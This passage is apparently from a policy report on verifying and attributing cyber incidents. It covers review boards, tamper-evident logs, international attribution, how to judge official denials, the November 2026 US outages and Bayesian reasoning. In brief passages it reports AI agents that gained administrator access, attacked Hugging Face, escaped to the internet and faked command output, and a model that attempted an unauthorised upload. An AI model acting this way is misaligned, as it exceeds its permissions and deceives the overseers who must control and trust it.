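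The US Cyber Safety Review Board's last completed review, published in April 2024, concerned Storm-0558, a Chinese group that had used a Microsoft signing key to read customers' email. The board found that the hackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft corrected its public theory about the key while the board was questioning the company.

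The review also shows that outside examiners cannot make up for missing evidence. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, but because logs were missing, the board could not determine which, if any, was right.

Of the four tests, the board did best on publication, since it openly criticised one of the government's largest suppliers. It was weaker on access because it could not issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence), so a less cooperative company could have refused to answer its questions. It also could not choose its own cases. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that only the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of CISA could assign it an incident. Biden had ordered the board to begin with SolarWinds, but it reviewed a flaw in the Log4j software instead.

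The board lost its independence in January 2025. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed the members of all its advisory boards in the first week of President Trump's second term. The dismissals ended the board's unfinished investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone networks. DHS said it was cutting costs. Whatever the motive, a government that can dismiss its investigators during a case can avoid findings it dislikes.

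Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that nothing prevented conflicts of interest on the old board. That is a fair worry when cybersecurity executives help to judge other technology companies. It is a reason for better membership rules, but DHS has instead left the board empty. A nominee for deputy secretary told senators that the board would return "at the right time", according to MeriTalk. In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked for its return (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). By late November 2026, DHS had announced no new members.

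Two bills would create a successor. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the one that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The members could issue subpoenas. They would not assign legal fault, which should make witnesses more willing to talk. They would have to publish their findings and run an anonymous system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

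Markey's board would meet the tests better than the old one, provided the president could not dismiss its members early. But it would concentrate on federal systems and critical infrastructure, and the United States has not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector, so a quiet theft of weights from a private laboratory might fall outside its scope.

The other bill, the bipartisan ROOT CAUSE Act of November 2026, would put a similar board inside CISA, which is part of DHS, the department that removed the last board's members. Both bills were in committee in late November and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan their own investigations of AI companies.

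The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre is not a substitute for an outside check, because it assesses models, not intrusions, and has stopped publishing its research. Officials also recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Fingerprints and append-only logs

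Cryptography can help with one part of an outside check, which is showing that nobody changed the evidence between the incident and the examination. It uses the same kind of fingerprint that can reveal whether someone has altered a model's weights. A company can commit itself to a file without showing it to anyone:

1. On the day it discovers the intrusion, the company copies its logs into one archive file and adds a long random number.
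2. It calculates the file's fingerprint, which takes up 32 bytes, and publishes it somewhere it cannot edit later, such as a newspaper.
3. Months afterwards, it gives the file to an examiner.
4. The examiner calculates the fingerprint again and compares it with the published one.

If the two fingerprints match, the file existed on the day of publication and nobody has changed it since. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, and the random number stops people from testing guesses about them. To cheat, the company would have to prepare two different files with the same fingerprint, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with a standard method. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take roughly 10 trillion years.

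A government could use the same procedure when it accuses another state. It could publish the fingerprint of its intelligence file at once and open the file decades later, when its sources are safe. Historians would then know that officials had not written the evidence after the accusation, but not whether it was genuine. A dishonest government could also publish fingerprints of several contradictory files and open only the one that later suited it, so observers need to count how many it has published.

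An append-only log extends the idea to records that keep arriving. Suppose it holds four records, A, B, C and D. The company calculates a fingerprint for each record, then one for A's and B's fingerprints together and another for C's and D's. It combines those two into a top fingerprint and publishes it. To prove that C is in the log, the company gives the examiner record C, the fingerprint of D, and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The examiner can then rebuild the top fingerprint and check that it matches the published one, without seeing A, B or D.

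The proof stays small as the log grows, because doubling the number of records adds only one fingerprint to it. With 1,048,576 records (2²⁰), the pairing takes 20 rounds, so the examiner needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A list of every record's fingerprint would take about 34 million bytes.

Each time the company publishes a new top fingerprint, it can also supply a short proof that the new log begins with the entire old log. The company could not produce that proof if it had rewritten or deleted an earlier record. It could still show different logs to different people, so observers must compare the top fingerprints they receive. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose falsely issued website certificates.

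Such a log would have helped METR and Redwood. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The team thought it unlikely that agents had edited old messages but could not rule it out. The team could have ruled it out if OpenAI had been publishing a top fingerprint every hour.

But a fingerprint can't prove that a record was true when it was written. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of at least one command, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. A perfect log would have preserved those fakes. Similarly, if an intruder takes over the machine that measures network traffic and makes it record 2 gigabytes instead of 1,000, the log will prove only that the machine recorded 2.

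A proof that one record is present also does not show that another is absent, so to check a claim that no large transfer took place, the examiner would still have to search all the traffic records for the period.

### Checks between states

When one state accuses another of stealing or sabotaging AI, no examiner has authority over both, and each side suspects any examiner the other proposes.

#### Giving intelligence to an international body

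In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that states often know of violations but keep quiet to protect their sources. A state can instead share its intelligence with an international body that can keep secrets, and the body can act on the intelligence without publishing it. One of their main examples is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

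In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that samples from North Korea did not match the plutonium production it had declared. The United States then gave the agency satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. When the agency demanded to inspect the sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs were persuasive because the inspectors could compare them with their own measurements.

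When an outside body relies on intelligence from states, the accused may not be able to examine the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency received intelligence about alleged weapons research in Iran, but the suppliers did not allow it to give Iran copies of some documents. Iran called the material forged, but documents are hard to rebut without copies to examine. States with large intelligence services also choose which violations to report, so the body will mostly receive reports about their rivals.

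For a claimed theft of weights, such a body could compare intelligence from several states with the victim's logs and announce whether they were consistent. It could not establish that the accused state was running the copy unless its inspectors could enter that state's data centres, and no international body has that power over AI. To check a claim of sabotage, the body would mainly need the victim's records, which a state might be reluctant to show to foreigners.

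#### The nuclear accident convention

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not tell the world until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify the IAEA and countries that may be affected "forthwith" if an accident could send a significant release of radiation across a border. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later its likely cause and radiation measurements.

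The convention has no penalty for failing to report a release, but a state that hides a large one is likely to be caught because other countries can measure the radiation. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak nuclear complex lies. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no state admitted to an accident, but the measurements still established that a release had occurred and roughly where.

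The theft of a model releases nothing that a neighbouring state could measure. An AI convention on this pattern could set a deadline and a contact point, and would be useful when a state wanted to warn others, for example about agents that had escaped from a laboratory. It could not expose a state that stayed silent about a theft, and it would do little to settle whether a failed training run was sabotage.

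#### A body to name culprits

*Stateless Attribution* (2017), a RAND study that Microsoft supported, proposed an international consortium to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings on who was responsible. Technical experts from universities and companies would run it, and governments would not be members, so no state could veto a finding. With access to the victim's logs, the consortium could settle whether an intrusion had occurred and test the technical case against a suspect. It would probably struggle to identify the most skilled intruders, because governments often identify them through secret intelligence that those governments might not share.

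Experience with chemical weapons suggests that governments should have no veto. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint mechanism to identify who had used such weapons in Syria. In October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. The next month Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate, which ended the investigators' work but left their finding in place.

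Eichensehr, who wants states to publish enough evidence for others to check, sees advantages in the current arrangement, where many governments and companies investigate separately. A single body could be wrong or captured, while several investigators can expose one another's errors. This arrangement works well for attacks with many victims, such as those by QTFY, but less well for the theft of one model from one laboratory. In that case only the victim has the records, so a body with guaranteed access to them would help most.

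#### The American and Chinese channel

After a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel does not verify the messages it carries. If Washington asked whether Beijing had stolen a model, Beijing would say no whether or not it had.

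Comparing records could still resolve some misunderstandings. Suppose that agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese data centre by accident. The United States could quickly send the server addresses, times and credentials the agents had used, and China could compare them with its own logs, much as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. A match would confirm which agents had got in, and the early admission would be some evidence that nobody had ordered the attack. After deliberate theft or sabotage, the culprit has no reason to share its records.

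Earlier channels also worked only as well as the governments wanted them to. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a line set up for cyber incidents to warn Russia about interfering in the American election, and Russia kept denying that it had interfered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

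## Answering a denial, and denying an attack

Most public accusations of hacking meet a denial, and some denials come before any accusation. A government accused of an intrusion may deny responsibility, a victim may deny that anyone got in, and officials may deny that an attacker caused a computer system to fail. People make these three denials for different reasons, and each needs different evidence to support it.

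### Why people deny, and when to believe them

In March 2022 the security firm Mandiant reported that a Chinese state-backed group had broken into the networks of at least six American state governments. *Cybersecurity firm says Chinese hackers breached six US state agencies* (Lyngaas, 2022) quotes the Chinese embassy's reply that China opposed "cyberattacks of any kind" and "groundless accusations". The quoted reply addresses none of Mandiant's details, such as the software flaw that the hackers used in two of the states. The embassy could have given the same reply to any accusation, so, like Beijing's reply to the distillation charges of 2026, it is very weak evidence of innocence.

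An innocent government could make its denial more credible by offering something that a guilty one would want to avoid. If the accuser has named a server, the accused government could let outside investigators copy the server's disk, which might show that somebody else had hijacked it. An innocent government might still refuse, because the disk could also expose its own intelligence work. A record of past admissions also makes a denial more credible. OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its denial in another case would carry slightly more weight than one from a party that has never admitted anything.

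A victim may deny an intrusion to avoid alarming customers or voters, or because it has not finished investigating. On 29 August 2025 Kristi Noem, then US Homeland Security Secretary, announced that an intruder had breached the network of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) but said that "no sensitive data was extracted". Lyngaas and Cohen (2025), in *Hacker stole sensitive FEMA and border patrol data in months-long breach*, describe an internal document that contradicts her. According to the document, officials confirmed on 10 September that the hacker had stolen data about employees of FEMA and the border agency.

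Noem may have believed her statement when she made it, but her department was still cleaning up the breach a week later. She could have said that investigators had found no theft so far and listed the records they had searched. A victim's denial is most informative when it is that specific and someone else holds records that could contradict it.

Officials who deny that a failure was an attack usually want to prevent panic. In November 2026, after a string of computer failures, reporters asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether anxious Americans might start stockpiling or withdrawing money from banks, according to IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Says US Is 'Not Under Systemic Attack'* (2026). Officials have a legitimate reason to prevent that whether or not there was an attack. Outsiders learn much more from a denial that also identifies the cause of the failure.

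### Kudankulam and Stuxnet

On 28 October 2019, security researchers pointed out a sample of the Dtrack spyware on a public website for uploading suspicious files. The sample contained details of the internal network at Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear power plant. Pukhraj Singh, a former analyst at an Indian intelligence agency, wrote that intruders had gained high-level access to the plant's network and that he had warned the government in early September.

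The next day the plant's information officer said the reports were false. He said the control systems were not connected to the internet or any outside network, and that an attack on them was "not possible". On 30 October NPCIL, the state-owned company that runs the plant, confirmed that there had been malware in its system. The infected computer belonged to someone on the administrative network, and India's computer emergency team had told the company about the infection on 4 September.

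NPCIL had known about the malware for nearly eight weeks when the plant issued its denial, though the officer who wrote the denial may not have. The company never explained why it changed its position, but the most likely reason is that anyone could download the sample and see the plant's details in it, which made a flat denial untenable. An opposition member of parliament had also publicly demanded an explanation. No public evidence contradicts the plant's narrower claim that the malware did not reach the reactor controls, but the sample did not show that it had.

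Iran took about two months to change its account of Stuxnet. In September 2010 officials acknowledged that Stuxnet had infected some 30,000 computers in the country, including staff computers at the Bushehr nuclear power station, but denied that it had damaged the station's main systems. On 23 November Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said his staff had caught the virus before it could do harm. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told reporters that Iran's enemies had used software to cause problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

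By then outsiders had two kinds of evidence. On 12 November the security firm Symantec had published an analysis showing that Stuxnet changed the speed of motors running at frequencies typical of centrifuges. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors' counts of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant also suggested that Iran had taken about 1,000 out of service around the end of 2009. Ahmadinejad did not say why he spoke when he did. Attackers had killed an Iranian nuclear scientist that day, which gave him another reason to present Iran as a victim.

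In both cases, the victim did not control the evidence that undermined the denial. A developer that denied the theft of a model would rarely face such evidence.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures in the United States disrupted email, air travel, banking and a classified network. The table lists the five most prominent failures.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | First explanation | Fullest explanation reported by 4 December |
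|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other services, for almost 24 hours | "A technical issue not related to cyber or AI" | A dormant fault, extra traffic and missing capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and communications at 17 of 22 regional centres; flights could not take off for over four hours | Too much data on an old network | A new router flooded the network after a faulty installation |
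| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Transactions, with delays at several banks | A "software bug" | The same |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | An internal update | The same |
| 17 November | NSA | A classified internal network | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | Urgent patching of web software |

ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) adds smaller failures at United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott.

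#### What officials said

On 16 November Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News with "98% certainty" that the country was not seeing a cyberattack. According to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), his reasons were that nobody had claimed responsibility and that intelligence officials saw no suspicious traffic going in or out. He also passed on a theory from an unnamed person in the technology industry that AI programs repairing their own code had overwhelmed older systems.

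Two days later Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes, and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack", according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of hostile involvement. This sounds stronger than Clayton's denial but is a weaker claim, because it means only that nobody had found signs of an attack, not that none had happened.

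Mullin gave no basis for the 98% figure, and it is unclear whether he meant each outage or all of them together. Five outages were in the news by then, at Microsoft, the FAA, United, JPMorgan and the payroll company Workday. If he was 98% sure that each one was not an attack, and they were unrelated, as he believed, the chance that none was an attack was 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

Some of Mullin's reasons are also stronger than others. Activists and extortionists usually announce themselves, so the lack of a claim is evidence against their involvement, but it is little evidence against spies and saboteurs, who would keep quiet anyway. The lack of suspicious traffic is better evidence if intelligence officials could see inside these companies' private networks, but he did not say how much they could see.

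#### The doubts

Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, complained in the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* that organisations were denying an attack while admitting that they did not know the cause: "If you don't know, how do you know it's not a cyberattack?" A company with complete login and traffic records could rule out an attack before finding the bug that stopped its machines. The FAA reported no sign of a cyberattack while it was still looking for the root cause, but outsiders could not tell whether it had such records.

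T.J. Marlin, a technology executive, called so many coincidental failures "statistically improbable". Whether he is right depends on how common such failures are. If they happened independently and averaged one a week, six or more would occur in about one six-day period in 3,800. But journalists were looking for more failures after the first two, and they counted a sign-in problem at Marriott and an outage that only a few thousand Apple users had reported. If failures that small average three in six days, the chance of six or more rises to about 8%.

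Marlin suspected that a shared vendor, update or dependency was the cause, which would not require an attacker. Senator Mark Warner suggested one such cause, that AI was finding software flaws so quickly that organisations were rushing to patch them and straining old systems. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer wanted a "red team" of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view and report to Congress by 1 December.

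#### What Microsoft found

Microsoft's first denial, in a post on X, was hardly more than an assertion. Its later reports were far more detailed. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the failure developed as follows:

1. From July, Microsoft installed a faulty fix on its gateway servers, which route customers' traffic. It caused no trouble for more than three months.
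2. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, traffic from the Teams messaging service moved to the gateway that also handled email. About 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service.
3. About 15 hours later, under North America's peak load, the fault made servers stop responding.
4. Their traffic moved to other servers, which failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive.

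Microsoft also explained that its tests missed the fault because they used older machines with fewer processor cores. It again ruled out a cyberattack, and also ruled out the use of AI tools.

Customers can compare some of these times with their own records, but only Microsoft can inspect the servers. The account is still more persuasive than the first post, because many engineers could expose it if Microsoft had made it up. It also opens Microsoft to blame for weak testing and failed safeguards, when one consultancy had put the losses at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

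#### What the air-traffic investigation found

The FAA's explanation took longer, and federal officials cancelled a press conference they had planned for Thanksgiving week. The search centred on a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, which the contractor L3Harris had installed while replacing copper wire with fibre. By 2 December, five parties had given their versions:

- *L3Harris* blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which flooded the network with messages.
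- *Bryan Bedford*, the FAA's administrator, blamed a bad installation. A technician had tried and failed in October. On 13 November he "forced it through", unaware that the fibre line had a fault (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*).
- *Sean Duffy*, the Transportation Secretary, called it "our vendor's error" and said that L3Harris had misconfigured the router (WPXI's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*).
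- *Cisco*, whose routers the flood overwhelmed, concluded that L3Harris had switched on a broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network.
- *Hewlett Packard Enterprise*, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new router, said that it had worked as the installer configured it (WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*).

The parties disagree about who was at fault, but their accounts of the mechanism are consistent. L3Harris would have had the most to gain from blaming a hacker, although it would then have had to explain how one got into a network it runs. When parties with opposing interests and their own technical knowledge all describe an accident, an attack is much less likely.

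Duffy told senators, "We've asked for the logs and they won't give them to us", while L3Harris said it had given "full access to all logs", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate. If Duffy is right, officials ruled out an attack in November without some of the most relevant records. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports that the FAA had also been unable to interview the technician.

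Marlin had mocked the FAA for blaming first a copper wire, then a vendor, an overloaded network and a router. These turned out to be parts of the same event. Something similar happened after an FAA outage in January 2023. The agency first suspected a damaged database file, then found that contractors had accidentally deleted files, according to The Hill's *FAA finds outage was unintentionally caused by contractors*. A new explanation should reduce trust when it contradicts the old one, but here the new explanations mostly added detail.

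The administration had its own interest in how the halt was explained. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that after the halt, Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA to $50 billion, and President Trump blamed an "ancient" system. In December, Bedford and Duffy put much of the blame on a new router and its installation. Their account is more believable because it did less to support the funding request.

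#### Why a specific cause persuades

An official can say "there is no evidence of a cyberattack" about any failure, even before anyone has looked. Bedford's account includes a place, a date and a mistake, so the technician, the contractor or either router maker could contradict it. It also explains the failure, so there is less reason to suspect an attack. An intruder could still have altered the router's settings, but would have had to do so just as a technician was struggling with the same router.

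The NSA's explanation was much harder to test. The agency attributed the slowdown to "scheduled routine maintenance", but Clayton linked it the same day to patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that multiple sources described the patching as urgent, and that the NSA had joined a 21 October warning to patch immediately. The NSA may have installed an urgent patch during scheduled maintenance, but calling the work "routine" hid its urgency, which was the most informative part. The agency's network has no connection to the public internet, which makes an outside attack harder, but outsiders can check almost nothing about it.

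PHP also cannot explain the whole series. Microsoft traced its outage to its own July fix, and the FAA traced its halt to a router. JPMorgan and Apple named only a type of cause, so their denials are plausible, but readers must take them largely on trust.

### Intrusions in the same weeks

At the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), an intrusion did lead to outages that week. On 16 November, the day Mullin gave his figure of 98%, an official told staff by email that the department's security centre had "uncovered a security incident". Resetting every database password was causing outages, including in systems that farmers use for loans and aid. Hindustan Times' *US agriculture department hit by cyber breach* reports that Richard Fordyce, the undersecretary responsible, at first told the farming news outlet DTN, "We will occasionally have outages sometimes because there's updates".

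By 20 November Fordyce had confirmed a cyberthreat and said that no data had been lost (Hindustan Times' *Hackers breach US agriculture department's farmer payment system that handles loans, insurance*). But IBTimes UK's *US Agriculture Department Hack Raises Fears Over Food Safety Data* cites reports that officials had not established whether anyone had taken information. Fordyce's assurance came four days after the email, so it deserves the same caution as Noem's.

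Mullin and Clayton had been talking about other outages, so this case does not refute them. But it shows that an outage caused by an intrusion can easily be blamed on "updates", and that anyone who thought their assurances covered every federal outage that week was mistaken.

Reports of three more intrusions followed within days. The table separates what officials had confirmed from what rests on unnamed sources.

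| System | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| USDA loan and payment systems | A cyberthreat caused delays; Fordyce says no data was lost | Hackers got into the payments database |
| The FBI's National Crime Information Center | No FBI confirmation as of 21 November; Trump said he had "just heard" about the hack | Hackers got into the database |
| An intelligence system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information | The office of the Director of National Intelligence reported no disruption to "critical capabilities or classified systems"; the CIA declined to comment | Hackers got in and copied unclassified data |
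| The Air Force's Cloud One computing platform | The Air Force does not comment on specific networks | Hackers got in, and the discovery disrupted updates and other work |

The intelligence office's statement, which Business Today carries, does not deny an intrusion. It is consistent with the theft of unclassified data that TechRadar describes in *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. The Jerusalem Post, however, called the CIA and FBI systems "classified" in a page title but only "sensitive" in the article itself.

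The FBI case rests on several anonymous accounts. CNN's *The FBI was hacked again* (2026) cites two people briefed on the investigation, and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Investigates Reported Breach of NCIC Crime Database* (2026) reports that Fox News had three sources. Trump treated the hack as real in his remark, but he gave no technical details and may have been repeating news reports.

The evidence that Cloud One was breached is stronger than the official silence suggests. In *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, Stone and Satter (2026) cite five sources, including three people who confirmed the breach. Stone and Satter also describe paused migrations, blocked updates and withdrawn administrator rights, details that many of the platform's users could contradict if they were false. They could not establish who the hackers were or whether they took anything.

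The Air Force's refusal to comment does not confirm the report. If an agency denied every false report and refused to comment only on true ones, each refusal would reveal that a report was true. If it refuses to comment on any report, outsiders can infer nothing from a refusal. A Pentagon official weakened this policy a little by also calling the department's systems "safe, secure", according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked*. That statement is too general to establish whether anyone got into Cloud One.

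#### The link to China and Artex

On 4 December The New York Times reported that American officials increasingly believed hackers with ties to China were behind the intrusions. India TV News' *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool* lists the intelligence system, the FBI database and the USDA, but not Cloud One. The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released that summer to help organisations test their own defences. It can find weaknesses and attack many targets in quick succession.

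No agency had publicly named a culprit, and Reuters could not verify the report. Investigators did not yet know whether the hackers had reached sensitive information or had mostly been probing. Hindustan Times reports that Trump answered, "We spy on China, they spy on us". He took Chinese espionage for granted but confirmed nothing about these cases.

The use of Artex is weak evidence of who was responsible. Its developer had published it openly, researchers at the security firm Censys found more than a thousand installations, and Microsoft reported on 25 November that both criminals and state hackers were using it. Officials may have better evidence that they did not share.

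CISA's alert of 30 November is firmer evidence because the agency issued it under its own name. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools, some of them in federal civilian departments, but it did not identify the victims or any countries. The public record therefore shows that AI-assisted intrusions into American government systems happened, but the link between particular intrusions and China rests on leaks. None of these accounts reports the theft of an AI model, because the intruders used AI to attack other systems.

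### How to answer a denial

An accuser should respond to a denial by first restating the narrow claim. Denials often answer a bigger accusation than anyone can prove, as when the officer at the Kudankulam nuclear plant defended the reactor controls. The accuser should then ask about the smaller fact, such as whether a particular program ran on a particular computer in September. A denier who avoids such a question shows that the denial covered less than it seemed to. This approach requires the accuser to give up the dramatic version of the story, and newspapers may describe that as a retreat.

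An accuser can also answer a denial by releasing evidence it had held back. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and for days the Soviet government would not admit it. On 6 September the American ambassador to the United Nations played recordings of the pilot's radio messages to the Security Council. The Soviet government acknowledged the same day that its fighter had ended the flight. The recordings came from Japan, and their release revealed some of what Japan could intercept.

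Holding evidence back can make a false denial riskier, because the denier may commit to a story that the evidence then disproves. But it also weakens the first accusation, and sceptics may wonder whether the accuser made up the new evidence after the denial. An accuser can remove much of that suspicion by publishing a cryptographic hash of the evidence with the first accusation.

If the dispute continues, the accuser can invite an outside check. The check exposes the accuser's own failings and can take months, and the other side may refuse to take part. In 1983, the United Nations' aviation agency investigated the loss of the airliner without the flight recorders, which the Soviet Union had secretly recovered. Russia handed over the tapes only in 1993. An invitation also means little unless the examiner gets the records. In the dispute between Duffy and L3Harris, a dated list of the logs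 that the FAA requested and received would settle more than either side's assurances.

Finally, the accuser has to concede errors. American officials at first said they had no sign of warning shots before the airliner went down. On 11 September, five days after playing the recordings, they published a corrected transcript in which the Soviet pilot reported firing his cannon. The Soviet Union could use this to support its claim that it had warned the plane, but the main accusation stood. The Justice Department's correction over QTFY had a similar drawback, because a newspaper presented it as a response to China's protest.

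## Judging a disclosure from outside

Someone who cannot see the logs can still work out how much confidence the published evidence supports. The procedure below has six steps, most of which require only the announcement and a few news reports.

### Six steps, applied to one accusation

In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere accused Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model made by its Chinese competitor Alibaba, of trying to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that the attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. The accusation matters because organisations can download Qwen, an open-weight model, and run it on their own servers, often to keep sensitive data in-house.

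1. **Write down the exact claim.** Cohere claimed that the model attempted an upload inside a sealed test. It did not claim that any data had left anyone's computer, and it said that it could not establish whether the behaviour was deliberate. A reader who remembers the story as "Alibaba's model steals data" is judging a different claim.
2. **List who gains if people believe it.** Cohere competes with Alibaba, so a careless or false accusation would be less surprising than one from a neutral laboratory.
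3. **Ask what the speaker would say if the claim were false.** A company inventing a scandal would have little reason to add that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. An honest mistake is more plausible. Critics objected that Cohere had supplied the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help, but a company that had misread its own test would reply in the same way.
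4. **Count independent sources.** Reuters, TechCrunch and IBTimes UK all covered the story, but the evidence in each case came from Cohere, so they count as one source.
5. **Look for a check.** Cohere published its raw test records and a script for reproducing the behaviour, and anyone can download the model. Few accusations are this easy to test. But someone who simply ran the model for 10,000 actions would have at most a 10% chance of seeing an attempt, and would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance. A few failed attempts to reproduce it would therefore prove little.
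6. **Date the judgement, and note what would change it.** In October 2026 it was reasonable to believe that the model had attempted the upload and to leave the reason open. Some researchers suspected a habit from training, since a model that had practised on systems that store files in Alibaba's cloud might do so by default. Independent tests could change either part of that judgement.

The second step may give different answers for different parts of one announcement. That same month, OpenAI said its internal models had helped link a recorder hidden in an executive conference room to a former engineer. The spying was embarrassing to report, but the claim about the models was good advertising. Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thought a human had done the key work. Pilton was also judging from outside, and the criminal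 allegations against the engineer do not depend on whether Pilton is right.

The date matters because the evidence can change a great deal within weeks. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, could get no comment from the FBI, and outsiders had no good way to answer the question in his headline. OpenAI published its full report five weeks later. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the report revealed that the models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team had noticed. Anyone who had concluded in July that the escape took OpenAI completely by surprise then had to revise that view.

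### An invented example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change a probability. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a laboratory's model weights. The laboratory's government would announce a real theft 50% of the time. When no theft had happened, it would still announce one 10% of the time, through error or dishonesty. The government now announces a theft.

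Among 1,000 hypothetical laboratories in this position, thieves have stolen the weights of 200, and the government announces 100 of those thefts. It also falsely announces thefts at 80 of the other 800. Of the 180 announcements, 100 are true, so the chance that this one is true is 100/180, or 56%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The announcement is five times as likely after a theft as without one (50% against 10%), a factor called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which convert to a probability of 1.25/2.25, again 56%.

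| What the outsider learns | Likelihood if there was a theft | Likelihood if there was none | Ratio | Change in the chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government announces a theft | 50% | 10% | 5 | 20% to 56% |
| It announces one, and would gain politically | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 20% to 29% |
| After the first announcement, the accused state denies it | 98% | 100% | 0.98 | 56% to 55% |
| After the first announcement, an independent forensic examiner finds signs of theft | Eight times the likelihood without a theft | – | 8 | 56% to 91% |
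| The government says nothing | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 20% to 12% |

A denial from the accused state is weak evidence of innocence because almost every guilty state would also issue one. Silence from this government is stronger evidence that no theft occurred, but it still leaves a 12% chance of theft because the government stays silent about half of real thefts. The disclosure model explains why it might not disclose a theft.

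The second and fourth rows can be combined. If the government had a political motive and the examiner then found signs of theft, the chance would rise from 29% to 77%. The accusation would then be more believable than one from a more trustworthy government without an independent finding, for which the chance is 56%.

### How the calculation goes wrong

#### Several reports, one origin

If an outsider read the announcement in three newspapers and counted each article as separate evidence, he would multiply the odds by five for each one and reach 97%. The correct figure is still 56%, because all three articles are based solely on the same announcement.

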